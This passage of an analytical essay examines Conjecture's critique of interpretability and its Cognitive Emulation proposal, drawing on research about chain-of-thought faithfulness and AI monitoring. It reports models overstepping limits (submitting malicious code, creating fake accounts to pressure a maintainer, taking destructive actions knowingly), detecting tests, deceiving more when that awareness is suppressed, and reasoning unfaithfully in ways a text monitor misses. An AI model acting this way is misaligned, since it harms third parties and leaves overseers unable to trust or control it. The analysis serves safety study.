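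Leahy's own post drew several objections. One commenter wondered where an AGI ends and its environment begins, and whether the system is the running software, the computers, the data centre or even the organisation that maintains it. Leahy took this as support for his argument, because it is tempting to study "just the model", which he did not think would be good enough in the long term. Another commenter pointed out that companies' AI systems could already call each other and write new software for their own use, which made it even harder to check every combination.

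The most direct challenge came from a commenter who argued that an AGI would not store much of its thinking outside the network, because sending data back and forth is slow, and that improving itself would be more efficient. Leahy strongly disagreed, replying that "AGI isn't magic", but he called the question a crux, meaning that the whole disagreement depended on it, and conceded that he might be wrong. Another objection was that a language model's environment is simply text, which researchers already have. The reply was that the argument concerned more general systems.

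By 2026 AI companies had language models working as agents, so the distinction between language models and more general systems mattered less. Leahy was right that such systems would do a lot of their thinking outside the network. They write out their reasoning before they act, run programs and read the results. Leahy had presented this external thinking as something extra for researchers to model. But much of it is in ordinary language or code, which people find far easier to read than weights, so it gave companies a way to monitor their models without understanding the networks at all.

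That advantage has started to shrink. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This gives some support to the commenter who expected efficient systems to reason internally. It also makes interpretability more important, since a monitor that reads only text will miss any reasoning a model doesn't write down.

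An incident in July 2026 supports Leahy's argument more directly. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often in replays of the scenario. But when asked separately about such an attack, the model often described it as harmful. Because the same network's answers could differ from its actions, investigators had to recreate the setting to learn what it would do.

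Interpretability still contributed to inquiries of this kind, including Anthropic's own investigation of the July incident. According to Lindsey, such inquiries often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which features of the situation influenced it, and researchers can study both by looking inside the network. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document about the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is the kind of coarse fact about an agent at work that the commenter on the 2022 essay had hoped for, and it makes it less likely that the model hadn't recognised the actions as wrong. As Leahy argued, understanding the network is not enough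 to predict an advanced system, but researchers can still learn a good deal from studying it.

### Capabilities, oversight and safety-washing

Leahy's political objection was that most interpretability research would lead to more capable AI and not to better oversight, and that it would probably do more harm than good by default. He reasoned that the research can help people improve a network as well as check it, and that the organisations using it have no incentive to turn down gains in capability or to submit to monitoring and control.

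Suppose researchers at an AI company find the part of a model that makes it lose track of long tasks. The company could repair that part and sell a better product within weeks. It could also use the discovery to build an alarm that stops the model whenever it drifts from its instructions, but the alarm would cost money, interrupt customers and sometimes go off for no reason. A company racing its competitors will want the repair much more than the alarm. If most discoveries are like this, research meant to improve safety will mostly speed up the race.

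Other researchers shared at least part of this concern. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* warns that successful interpretability for safety could also be useful for capabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists benefits for understanding, control and alignment, but includes capability gains among the risks. Stephen Casper commented under Leahy's post that he had come to similar conclusions and had written a series about them. Another commenter agreed with Leahy and suggested sharing results only within a vetted network of people focused on safety. The commenter conceded that nobody could guarantee the network would keep to its purpose, particularly if capabilities companies recruited its members.

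Leahy qualified the political objection, writing that much of it followed from a lack of coordination and from the drawbacks of publishing in an adversarial environment. If governments could make companies submit to monitoring, or researchers could keep dangerous results private, the same discoveries might do more good than harm. Conjecture's infohazard policy was meant to keep such results private. The objection is therefore a stronger reason for Conjecture not to publish its interpretability research than to stop doing it.

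The concern that interpretability could make networks more capable is also hard to reconcile with the retrospective, where Conjecture's leaders complained that their interpretability work gave people nothing new to do. Work with no practical use can't do much to make networks more capable. The two positions are compatible if interpretability is useless at first and becomes dangerous once it succeeds, which may be what Leahy believed. But a company that took both seriously would expect its research either to fail or to help the wrong people, and Conjecture's published results don't provide evidence for the second outcome.

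Leahy also criticized work that had not yet had much effect on capabilities or safety. He called the research by Chris Olah's team brilliant and said he still endorsed it, but considered it extremely early science with steep obstacles. He believed it was currently more useful to companies like Anthropic as "a safety-washing tool" than for reducing the risk of catastrophe. Safety-washing means using safety research to make a company or product look safer than it is. This can happen even when the researchers are honest. If a company's researchers do excellent work on understanding small parts of a network, the public may conclude that the company understands the large models it sells.

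Interpretability is particularly open to this use because outsiders find it hard to check. Most people can read a conversation in which a company's model refuses to help with a crime and judge the refusal for themselves. But if the company publishes a diagram of the features active during the refusal, they have to trust the company's account or learn a lot of technical detail.

When Leahy made the charge in 2023, there was a large gap between what interpretability researchers had explained and what companies were selling. The gap has since narrowed in at least one respect, because Anthropic now uses interpretability to assess models before their release. In an early 2026 system card, Anthropic reported experiments with three interpretability methods: activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations; attribution graphs, which show which internal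 features contributed to a particular output; and inspection of the features found by sparse autoencoders.

Anthropic also used interpretability to look for signs that a model could tell it was being tested. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, has sections on measuring this awareness when the model does not state it, and on suppressing the internal activity that represents it. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the card, reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from one audit of the model's behaviour, its internal activity represented the possibility that it was in a test, which a monitor reading only its words would have missed.

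These findings are evidence against the claim that interpretability does not lead to oversight. They are also hard to describe as simple safety-washing. Anthropic reported that one of its models internally represented its actions as breaking the rules, and a company that wanted only to reassure people would have had little reason to publish that.

But oversight also requires that a bad result can change what a company does. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model's deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but still released the model, nine days after it published the Mythos Preview card. It may have had good reasons, because a rise in deception under an artificial intervention does not mean the model is deceptive in ordinary use. Still, the release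 fits Leahy's prediction that companies would not let monitoring hold them back.

Companies can also draw overconfident conclusions from these assessments. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's thoroughness and honesty but argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model could tell it was being tested. It also points out that the evaluator models came largely from the same family as the model being evaluated, so their agreement may have reflected shared assumptions. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because recently disclosed incidents had made it less certain. The company had therefore come to see its earlier estimate as too optimistic, despite its better tools.

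More general evidence about the companies' incentives tends to support Leahy's view. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources said the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Leahy expected this of institutions that take capability gains sooner than they accept limits. But the report doesn't show that interpretability research caused those gains, and the system cards offer better evidence that such research is used in safety assessments than that it contributes to capabilities.

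## What a cognitive emulation is

Developers would build a cognitive emulation, or CoEm, from parts they already understood, whereas interpretability researchers try to explain a finished network. Conjecture wanted such a system to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It aimed for a bounded system, meaning one whose greatest capabilities and possible effects people can predict before they use it. Conjecture did not expect a CoEm to share human values or to be safe without supervision.

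Five months after the February post, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) defined a CoEm more simply, as AI that does a task by following the steps a person would take. Developers would assemble it from components, train language models for specific, predictable jobs, and use those models sparingly.

### The five elements

The February post describes the concept through five elements, beginning with logical emulation. An emulator lets one machine run programs written for another. For example, a laptop can run a 1980s console game using software that reproduces what the console did with each instruction, even though the laptop's chips are quite different. Conjecture wanted to emulate human thought in this sense, without simulating neurons. A reasoning step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as its outputs and effects matched those of the human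 step and it did not "leak".

A leak is an effect a component has that its stated function does not account for. Suppose a repair firm uses a component to estimate the hours of work from a customer's description of a fault. If the estimate also rises when the customer writes in elegant prose, the component leaks. Its average error might still look acceptable, so the firm could use it for years without noticing the leak.

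Conjecture modeled its handling of leaks on the programming language Rust. A program that stores ten numbers may by mistake try to read an eleventh. In a language such as C, it can then use whatever is in the next piece of memory, and the mistake may cause trouble much later in an unrelated place. Rust prevents this by default. Programmers who need an operation that Rust can't check put it in a block marked "unsafe", so anyone looking for a memory fault knows where to start. Conjecture wanted people building AI systems to similarly mark the parts they did not understand.

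The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the proposal. Rust's compiler automatically checks code that isn't marked unsafe, and nobody has a comparable checker for reasoning. Even in Rust, a mistake inside an unsafe block can corrupt data that the safe code uses, so marking a risky part helps people find it but doesn't contain the damage.

The second element is to minimise Magic, Conjecture's word for computation that works but that nobody understands. Leahy said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he could not, for example, go into GPT and patch the thoughts that had led it to say a particular thing. Magic depends on what people know as well as on the system. Nanda's clock-arithmetic network became less Magical once he had found the trigonometry in it, although its weights had not changed. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but asked builders to use as little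 as they could and to keep track of where it was and why they needed it.

Third, builders should be able to predict, track and limit what the system can do. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a language model's loss will fall as they add data and computing power, but they can't predict from this which new abilities will appear. Conjecture cited GPT-3 as an example, because people discovered many of its capabilities only long after its release.

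The fourth element is to stay in the human regime, the range of abilities and failures seen in human beings. Conjecture valued this range because it is familiar. People have long experience of what goes wrong within it, and laws and office procedures are designed around its limits, such as the fact that nobody can read a million documents overnight. Conjecture did not think people were inherently aligned, or that a human mind would hold up through 100,000 years of improving itself.

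Finally, a CoEm should be as easy to redirect as a person. Speedrunners put enormous effort into the arbitrary goal of finishing a video game faster, and most workers will do many kinds of tasks for pay. Conjecture expected this flexibility to come fairly naturally with human-like thinking. It also expected that designers could largely leave out emotions, values and desires, but offered no evidence that human-like thinking would still work without them.

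Logical emulation and minimal Magic are instructions for building a CoEm. The other elements are mostly results Conjecture hoped those instructions would produce. But Conjecture also made some of those results part of the definition, since a system that its builders couldn't limit to human abilities would not count as a CoEm. This makes the target fairly clear but doesn't explain how to reach it. One commenter on Conjecture's post wrote that it sounded "like a wish to me, not like a research agenda".

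Human-like reasoning does not by itself keep a system at a human level. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, a reader's essay, distinguishes machines that think as well as people from machines that think in the same way. It also recounts that Leahy conceded in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023) that somebody could probably make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent just by "changing variables". Someone therefore has to enforce the limits on speed, memory and number of copies separately.

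### Two tests

Conjecture's line about chess works as a test of the system's reasons. Conjecture also proposed a swap test, under which it should be possible to replace the people in any scheme with CoEms without breaking the scheme or drastically altering its behaviour. It called this a good way to tell whether someone was building a CoEm or "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

A bank might have one clerk enter payments and another approve them. If it replaces the second clerk with an AI system, the system passes the swap test if the arrangement still catches roughly the frauds it used to catch. An opaque network trained on past approvals could pass the swap test for months, then approve a new kind of fraud that would have made any clerk suspicious. It would have failed the chess test from the start, because nobody knew its reasons. If the bank had relied on the clerk's slow pace to limit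 the losses from one bad day, a system that reasoned exactly as the clerk did could still fail the swap test by approving 10,000 payments an hour.

The swap test needs more detail before anyone could run it. Clerks differ, so a builder would have to decide which clerks to compare the system with and how large a difference counts as drastic. The builder would also have to test unusual situations, since the network in the example looked fine in ordinary ones.

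### Four chess players

Deep Blue was the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Engineers wrote its search procedure and worked with grandmasters on the rules for scoring positions, so it contained little Magic. But it examined around 200 million positions a second, which is not how people play chess.

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to decide which continuations to examine. Conjecture described AlphaZero as more powerful than Deep Blue and "in some sense" simpler, because Deep Blue needed a lot of custom human work. Most of AlphaZero's skill is in the network, and therefore in what Conjecture calls Magic.

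An engineer could train a network on millions of human chess games to predict the move that a person of a certain strength would make. Another engineer could build an explicit player, in which a small network suggests four or five moves and ordinary code chooses among them. The code looks a few moves ahead, applies principles such as keeping the king safe, and records why it rejected each alternative.

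| Condition | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | Move-predicting network | Explicit player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons | No | Partly at most | Unknown | Largely |
| Little Magic, clearly marked | Yes | No | No | Yes, in the move suggester |
| Predictable bounds | Largely | On effects, not strength | On effects, not strength | Largely |
| Human abilities and failures | No | No | Mostly | Yes, if its speed and depth are capped |
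| Easy to redirect | No | Only by retraining | Only by retraining | Within chess |

Only the explicit player comes close to being a CoEm. The move-predicting network might play more like a human, blunders included, but its builder couldn't explain why it made them. Chess also makes the third condition too easy to meet, because the worst any of these programs can do is choose a bad move. A system that sends emails or spends money can do far more damage.

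A commenter on Conjecture's post, a modest club-level chess player, questioned whether human reasons were understandable in the first place. The commenter looked only a few moves ahead, no deeper than as a beginner, and had heard that grandmasters looked no deeper either. Most of the commenter's skill came from "an entirely opaque intuition" about which moves and positions were good, trained through puzzles and games. AlphaZero seemed to the commenter to play the same way.

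If that is right, two of Conjecture's conditions conflict, because a faithful emulation of a chess player would contain as much Magic as the player. Conjecture had already acknowledged that much of human intuition is Magic. Its approach lets a builder put intuition in a marked component with a narrow function, such as suggesting five moves, and make everything around it explicit. But for the explicit chess player, that component would supply most of the skill. The approach is more promising for tasks like checking an invoice, where people can state most of their reasons.

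### Uploads, imitations and older AI

Despite the similar names, cognitive emulation is different from whole-brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a person's brain and simulate its neurons on a computer. The result is called an upload or, in the economist Robin Hanson's term, an "em". People who consider uploads a safe route to AGI trust the copying process because they expect an accurate copy to act like the person, even though the upload itself remains a black box. Conjecture wanted a system that people could trust because they understood it, regardless of the process that produced it.

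Several readers missed this difference. One asked how the proposal differed from theoretical neuroscience. Another, who had studied neuroscience, treated it as a plan for "brain-like AGI". This reader pointed out that simplifying an upload makes it run much faster, but with enough simplification it is no longer clearly the brain of the person who was trusted. A CoEm doesn't copy a particular person's brain, so its builders have to show that each component can be trusted.

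A language model that imitates a person also differs from a cognitive emulation. Training on human text rewards the model for producing words like those people write, however it produces them. Telling a model to behave like a kind and careful accountant changes its words without making the computation behind them any easier to understand. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from earlier work at Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

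The July introduction went further, claiming that large language models use logic "entirely different" from human thinking. The addition example does not support so strong a claim, and neither does Nanda's network, because a person could recognise and follow its trigonometry. Conjecture's argument requires only the weaker claim that people cannot infer human-like computation from human-like words.

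Older AI research used less Magic. Symbolic AI programs apply hand-written rules to explicit symbols, and a cognitive architecture combines modules such as memory and planning to resemble a mind. One commenter thought CoEms resembled the AI people had tried to build before deep learning, and said this hadn't worked at all until researchers switched to Magic. Conjecture's proposal differs by allowing neural networks inside the components and by requiring human-like reasoning. Hand-written rules don't guarantee such reasoning; Deep Blue, for example, used explicit rules but didn't play chess the way people do.

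*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, a list of queries from other researchers, asked how much Conjecture would rely on cognitive architectures and why it would expect them to be human-like. Conjecture promised a follow-up post within weeks, and a commenter later asked whether it still planned to write one. Another reader of the February post compared the idea with Eric Drexler's "open agency" model, which also divides work among many components, and objected that dividing a system up does not automatically make it understandable, so someone has to demonstrate that each design is.

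Conjecture did not claim to have invented these ideas. It named as one forerunner Ought, a research organisation that argued for supervising a system's reasoning steps instead of judging only its results. In a literature review, for example, a supervisor would read the final summary and also check how the system chose the papers and what it took from each one. Conjecture also gave some credit to Paul Christiano, who had proposed breaking hard questions into smaller ones that people, with help from AI, could answer and check. A CoEm needs this kind of visible process, but its definition also covers whatever produces each step. A supervisor who saw only these steps could approve all of them without knowing that the component choosing the papers favours papers from famous universities.

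### Models that write out their reasoning

Reasoning models are the hardest case for the definition. They are language models trained to write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. In its July introduction, Conjecture promised systems that "show you how they work, in language you can read and follow". A reasoning model appears to do this, but whether it actually does depends on how the text relates to the computation that produces the answer.

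Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful if it gives a correct causal account of the computation at some level of detail. It must include the factors that mattered, though not every operation, and the answer must depend on the steps as written. This is close to Conjecture's requirement that a component should not behave in ways its description doesn't cover.

Models often fall short of it. In one case Barez and colleagues describe, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. In a larger set of tests with hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note a warning that such tests can overstate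 the problem. Still, a hint that changes the answer without appearing in the written reasoning is a leak in Conjecture's sense.

The text affects the answer more when the task is hard. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains of thought, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The small model Gemma-2-9B went on to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school arithmetic problems, 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks, and 64.5% when they altered numbers in difficult multi-step arithmetic. The model could solve easy problems without the written steps but often needed them for hard ones. The experiment measures how strongly the text affects the answer, but not whether the text accurately describes the computation.

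In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They trained probes on each model's activations to predict its final answer partway through its reasoning. They also had another language model judge from the text so far whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On questions that mainly required recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the other model could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became detectable in DeepSeek-R1's text and activations at nearly the same rate, though the match was looser for GPT-OSS.

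Other experiments found that models made decisions before writing out their justification. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settled on a stable answer well before they stopped reasoning, and that cutting off the remaining steps shortened the text by up to 55% with little effect on performance. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict whether a model would use a tool before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the model's activations to change the decision, its reasoning often justified the new choice.

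Even when a written step does affect the answer, readers may not be able to tell. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by rerunning the model many times from just before the step and just after it:

importance = P(same final answer, with the step) − P(same final answer, without it)

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect, while the second raised the probability from about 0.52 to 0.94, an importance of 0.42, even though the two look equally useful. Language models acting as judges identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but far less well than the measurements would have allowed. A model trained for the task did reasonably well on solutions that ended in a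 wrong answer but poorly on correct ones.

A language model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model has to work out that the animal is a spider and that spiders have eight legs, and it can do both without writing anything before the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a small set of internal representations that stand for words a model is ready to use but may never write. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

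A present-day reasoning model is therefore not a cognitive emulation, even though it is easy to redirect and, on hard problems, its text can be part of how it reaches an answer. One large opaque network still produces every step, so in the Rust comparison the whole program is inside the unsafe block. Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would show only which steps led to the answer, not how the network arrived at each step or what else the network could do.

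Separate components could remove some of these leaks. In the trigonometry example, the network that did the algebra could also see the hint. A designer could instead pass only the equation to an algebra component, so that it had no supplied answer to work backwards from. The component might still be an opaque network, and could still mishandle the equation in ways its stated function doesn't cover.

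## Whether a bounded system can be safe without being aligned

Conjecture hoped that limits on what a cognitive emulation could do, rather than good values, would make it safe enough to use. A cash machine, for example, has no values, but its daily withdrawal limit per card restricts the damage a fault can do. Conjecture called systems with predictable limits "a far simpler and useful step" towards solving alignment. Leahy was more pessimistic about alignment itself, and said in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023) that he did not know how to build an aligned system or even where to start.

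But a cash machine has one job, and Leahy wanted a CoEm to do science and run companies. Whether limits could make such a general system safe, and whether that would help, depends on five claims. Conjecture never set them out as a single argument, but they can be put in order:

1. Builders who understand the parts of a system can predict the limits of the whole.
2. Human-level abilities are a range that society knows how to manage.
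3. The ability to pursue assigned tasks can be separated from human drives and values.
4. Such systems would be useful enough to end the period of acute risk, when people can build dangerous AI but cannot yet make it safe.
5. They could arrive in time, before somebody builds a dangerous AGI.

If any of premises 1 to 3 is false, the system may not be safe to run. If premise 4 or 5 is false, the system may be safe but do little to reduce the danger from other developers' AI.

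### From understood parts to a bounded whole

Leahy's main evidence for premise 1 was the way people already make complicated things. He told Clearer Thinking that he didn't really know how his computer worked, but that he could find out. An engineer could show him the processor's blueprint, and he could read a book on transistors and check the operating system's source code. Thousands of people had to explain their work to each other to make the computer, so no step relied on reasoning that people cannot follow. A CoEm would work through the same kind of steps and produce a record of them along with its result. The user could pick any decision in the record and ask what evidence supported it.

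The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that scientists often make intuitive leaps and justify them only afterwards. Leahy largely agreed. He thought it might take 50 years of research to reproduce human intuition cleanly, and wanted to use language models in its place. But he also thought people overrate intuition, because most science and engineering happens on paper and between people, who have to compress their ideas into language before anyone else can use them.

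This makes it plausible that steps people understand can produce very complicated results, but understanding the steps may not be enough to predict everything the result can do. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a way to steal secrets from a computer by exploiting a feature that lets its processor guess which instructions come next. The feature had been in common processors for about two decades, and the engineers who designed it understood how it worked, so the system had almost none of what Conjecture calls Magic.

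Small errors also add up. Suppose a CoEm handles an insurance claim in 50 steps, and each step goes right 99% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all of them go right is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

So about four claims in ten would contain a mistake. To get 95% of claims right, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. Visible steps make this easier because somebody can check them one at a time. Catching nine out of ten errors and redoing those steps correctly would be enough.

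The steps may not fail independently, though. If the same language model does many of them, an unusual claim might cause errors at several of them. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all 50 succeed could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail on the same claim, to 99%, if they always fail together. Testing the steps separately would not show the builder where in that range the system falls. A checker built on the same model might also miss the errors.

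An unreliable system is not necessarily a dangerous one. Reliability and a bound on harm are different properties:

Reliability: P(the system does the task correctly) ≥ r

Bound: harm(x) ≤ B, for every input x

If separate software blocked payments above £1,000, the claims system could get 40% of its cases wrong and still not lose more than that on any of them. Another system might be right 99.99% of the time but have access to the insurer's whole bank account. Premise 1 requires a bound, so the arithmetic of the 50 steps does not refute it.

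If each of the 50 steps can spend at most £20, the whole system can spend at most £1,000, but limits on abilities are harder to combine. A component that can only write text is fairly harmless, and so is one that can only run programs its owner has approved. If someone connects them so that the second runs whatever the first writes, the pair can do anything a computer program can do. One commenter on Conjecture's post understood the proposal to mean that general intelligence would emerge from the interaction of fairly small components. If so, the system's most important ability would be one that none of its parts had.

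Leahy himself told Clearer Thinking that a CoEm would lose its bound, with fatal results, if someone put it in a loop like AutoGPT's and told it to build nanotechnology. AutoGPT, a program popular in 2023, had a language model make a plan, carried out the first step, and gave the result back to the model as its next input. Such a loop would be a few lines of code that anyone could understand. A prediction about a CoEm therefore holds only if the CoEm is used in the way its builders had in mind.

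A reader's essay from April 2023, responding to the proposal, suggested keeping the parts separate by not training the planning component on code. When that component needed software, it would write a specification in plain English, and a person or a specialised model would build the software from it. This division gives people a point at which to inspect the work, which is often easier than producing it. But the essay also compared CoEms with AutoGPT, because someone could later replace a weak component with a much stronger one without changing the rest of the design.

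Premise 1 is most convincing when something outside the system's reasoning enforces the limit, such as a spending cap or a missing network connection. But builders can also put a spending cap on an opaque network. Understanding the system would help them judge whether it could get around the cap, but that is the harder prediction, and Conjecture hoped to make it without offering a method.

### Human ability as a limit

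Conjecture argued that ordinary regulation would fail for AGI because laws rest on an unstated assumption that everyone subject to them has roughly human abilities. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that society could not contain a hostile Superman and is stable partly because no such people exist.

However, a system can match people in one respect and far exceed them in another. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation*, an essay from April 2023, describes a system that writes in seconds what would take a person hours and answers every email at once, when a busy person might take a week. Its author doubted that anyone knows which human limits keep society stable. In an authoritarian country, for example, many people may want to remove the ruler, but large protests usually have to grow out of small ones, which the police can suppress. CoEms that communicated and planned much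 faster than people might make such governments far less stable.

That might be a good outcome in itself. But no law mentions the slowness of protesters, and a builder can impose a human limit only after noticing that it matters. The essay granted that any AGI would change society severely and that CoEms might do so more mildly than the alternatives. This is a good reason to prefer CoEms to other kinds of AGI, but a weaker claim than premise 2.

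Copying raises a similar problem. When Leahy described the danger of uncontrolled AI to Clearer Thinking, he imagined 1,000 copies of a system as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, with no fear or mercy, each working ten times as fast as a person. Even if they worked only normal human hours, they would do 10,000 years of human work every year. Leahy thought that 1,000 sociopaths of that ability could probably destroy the world or at least start a third world war. He wasn't talking about CoEms, but none of the systems he imagined would be cleverer than von Neumann was.

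Leahy wanted CoEms to give their user about 1,000 helpers of human ability, rather than one helper 1,000 times as clever as a person. He said that if von Neumann couldn't have invented a technology, CoEms couldn't either. His own example of the computer counts against this, because no individual could have made it. He also argued that much human thinking takes place in tools and institutions rather than in any one brain. If he was right, 1,000 CoEms organised as an institution could invent things far beyond any one person. A builder would have to limit the number of copies and how they work together, as well as the ability of each one.

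Nobody knows the upper limit of human ability either. One commenter pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they had a positional number system, and then became surprisingly good at it. A CoEm might discover similar tricks for persuasion and convince its operators to release it. Reading its thoughts might not help, since somebody who looked into Einstein's mind without knowing any classical mechanics would have understood nothing. Another commenter found it somewhat reassuring that CoEms which wanted to escape would probably still have something like human values, and so would not want to kill everyone, though Conjecture intended to leave most of those values out.

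The bluntest objection was that society is not very good at managing human-level abilities. Conjecture had written that people have a lot of experience building systems that are "broadly beneficial and safe". A commenter replied that nobody seemed to know how to build even a company whose leaders behaved well, and cited the race between AI companies. Another commenter defended a modest version of Conjecture's claim, noting that food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times. A third replied by listing medicines that had been withdrawn from sale.

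Both sides of that exchange have a point, because institutions often reduce harm but do so largely by trial and error. For example, regulators withdraw a medicine after it has injured people, then use what they learned to test the next one better. Conjecture claimed only that human abilities work tolerably within familiar conditions, and the record supports that where society can survive its first mistakes. The record is much less reassuring about a mistake that thousands of fast copies of an AI system could spread before anybody noticed.

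### Reasoning without human drives

Conjecture wanted systems "as safe as humans, for the same reasons" that humans are safe. One commenter asked whether this would require knowing what those reasons are, which seemed difficult. It probably would, because if builders plan to reproduce human reasoning without emotions, values and desires, they need to know whether those are what make people safe.

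Leahy's explanation suggests that they were. He told Clearer Thinking that most people, like wind-up toys, pursue a goal for a certain number of steps and then stop. They put some effort into finding a better job, for instance, and settle for what they get. He also said that most people dislike hurting others, and that the law punishes those who do it anyway. Greenberg put more weight on competing drives, such as saving energy and protecting one's children, which keep each other in check. In both accounts, much of the safety comes from feelings and desires. Even the law depends on them, because the threat of prison doesn't deter a system that doesn't mind being locked up. Conjecture had listed emotions and self-preservation among the constraints that laws take for granted.

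Conjecture used speedrunners as an example of the flexibility it wanted CoEms to have, but four months after the February post, Leahy used them to explain why AI is dangerous. He expected AI systems to be more like speedrunners than like lazy people, because developers build AI to get the best possible score and have no reason to make it tired. A system that is easy to point at any goal and never gets bored lacks one of the limits that make people manageable.

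Leahy had a good reply to part of this. He said a CoEm would not be an agent or a person, but would add to its user's ability to think while the user supplied all the goals. A system with no goals of its own has no motive to seize power, so it doesn't need laziness or kindness to hold it back. But its safety would then be more like a calculator's than a person's, and its behaviour would depend heavily on who was using it. In Leahy's example, a user asks to be shot in the foot. An aligned system refuses and brings flowers instead, while a CoEm takes off the user's whole leg.

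This also makes Conjecture's swap test harder to pass. If a manager tells a bank clerk to approve an obviously fraudulent payment, the clerk may refuse out of honesty or fear of prosecution. A CoEm with neither motive would approve it, unless the bank had written a rule against that kind of payment. Banks would have to find every case where they relied on their employees' consciences and write a rule for it.

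It is also unclear whether useful reasoning can work without drives. In a separate forum discussion of brain-like AI, one participant argued that an algorithm resembling the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, could do nothing very useful without some reinforcement learning (learning from reward). If that is right, builders would have to put some motivation back in, and choosing the right one is the alignment problem again. Conjecture could answer that it was copying steps of reasoning, not the brain, and that a person could choose the goal of each step. That might work for checking a contract, but a system running a company would have to make thousands of small choices between instructions, and it would need some basis for making them.

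Other commenters defended the idea by arguing that people can do things to software that they can't do to each other. They could wipe a CoEm's memory, restore it to an earlier state and run it through the same situation thousands of times with small changes. They can do this with opaque networks too, but they would learn more if they could also read the system's reasons. When a critic complained that humans are hard to understand, hard to persuade and often unethical, a defender replied that it is enough for some people to be better, since builders could emulate them. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint, but it abandons premise 3, because the builders would be choosing whose values to copy and would need to check that the copy had them.

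### How Leahy would have used it

The usefulness of a CoEm is hard to separate from its danger. A commenter who had heard about the plan from somebody at Conjecture argued that one human-level system running at human speed would give a company nothing it couldn't get by hiring someone. A thousand of them running 1,000 times as fast would achieve a great deal, but they would be a completely different system, and somebody would have to align that system as a whole.

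Many systems would fall between those two cases. Fifty tireless researchers working at twice human speed could be very valuable in a field with few experts, and people might still be able to follow their work. Conjecture hoped CoEms would greatly speed up research on alignment and on how to reason well. But nobody knows how much more work alignment needs, and another commenter suspected that an AI able to help much with it would already be close to dangerous. If the gap between useful and dangerous is small, a builder would have to set the limit very precisely.

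In the April 2023 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leahy described a use for a secure CoEm that depended less on research. He would first use it to produce "massive amounts of economic value" and trade with everybody. He would offer people whatever they wanted in life in return for not building AGI. To keep the system secure, Conjecture would "fuse with one or more national governments" and work closely with politicians and intelligence services.

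The trade would have to satisfy every organisation able to build AGI, including those that expected AGI to be worth more than anything Leahy could offer. It would also need a way to catch anyone who took the payment and kept building AGI in secret. The CoEm's wealth would make an agreement more attractive, but enforcing it would take something else, such as inspections and penalties, which governments could provide without a CoEm.

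The reader's essay that quoted these remarks compared the system to a genie in handcuffs, kept in a vault by "the good guys". From outside, it would look much like any other company's secret AI, and the public would have to take its safety on trust. News that the design worked might also lead others to copy it without the precautions. Unlike its rivals, Conjecture could have shown an inspector the system's components and the reasons for its decisions. But only a few people could have inspected the system, because Leahy thought the design too dangerous to share.

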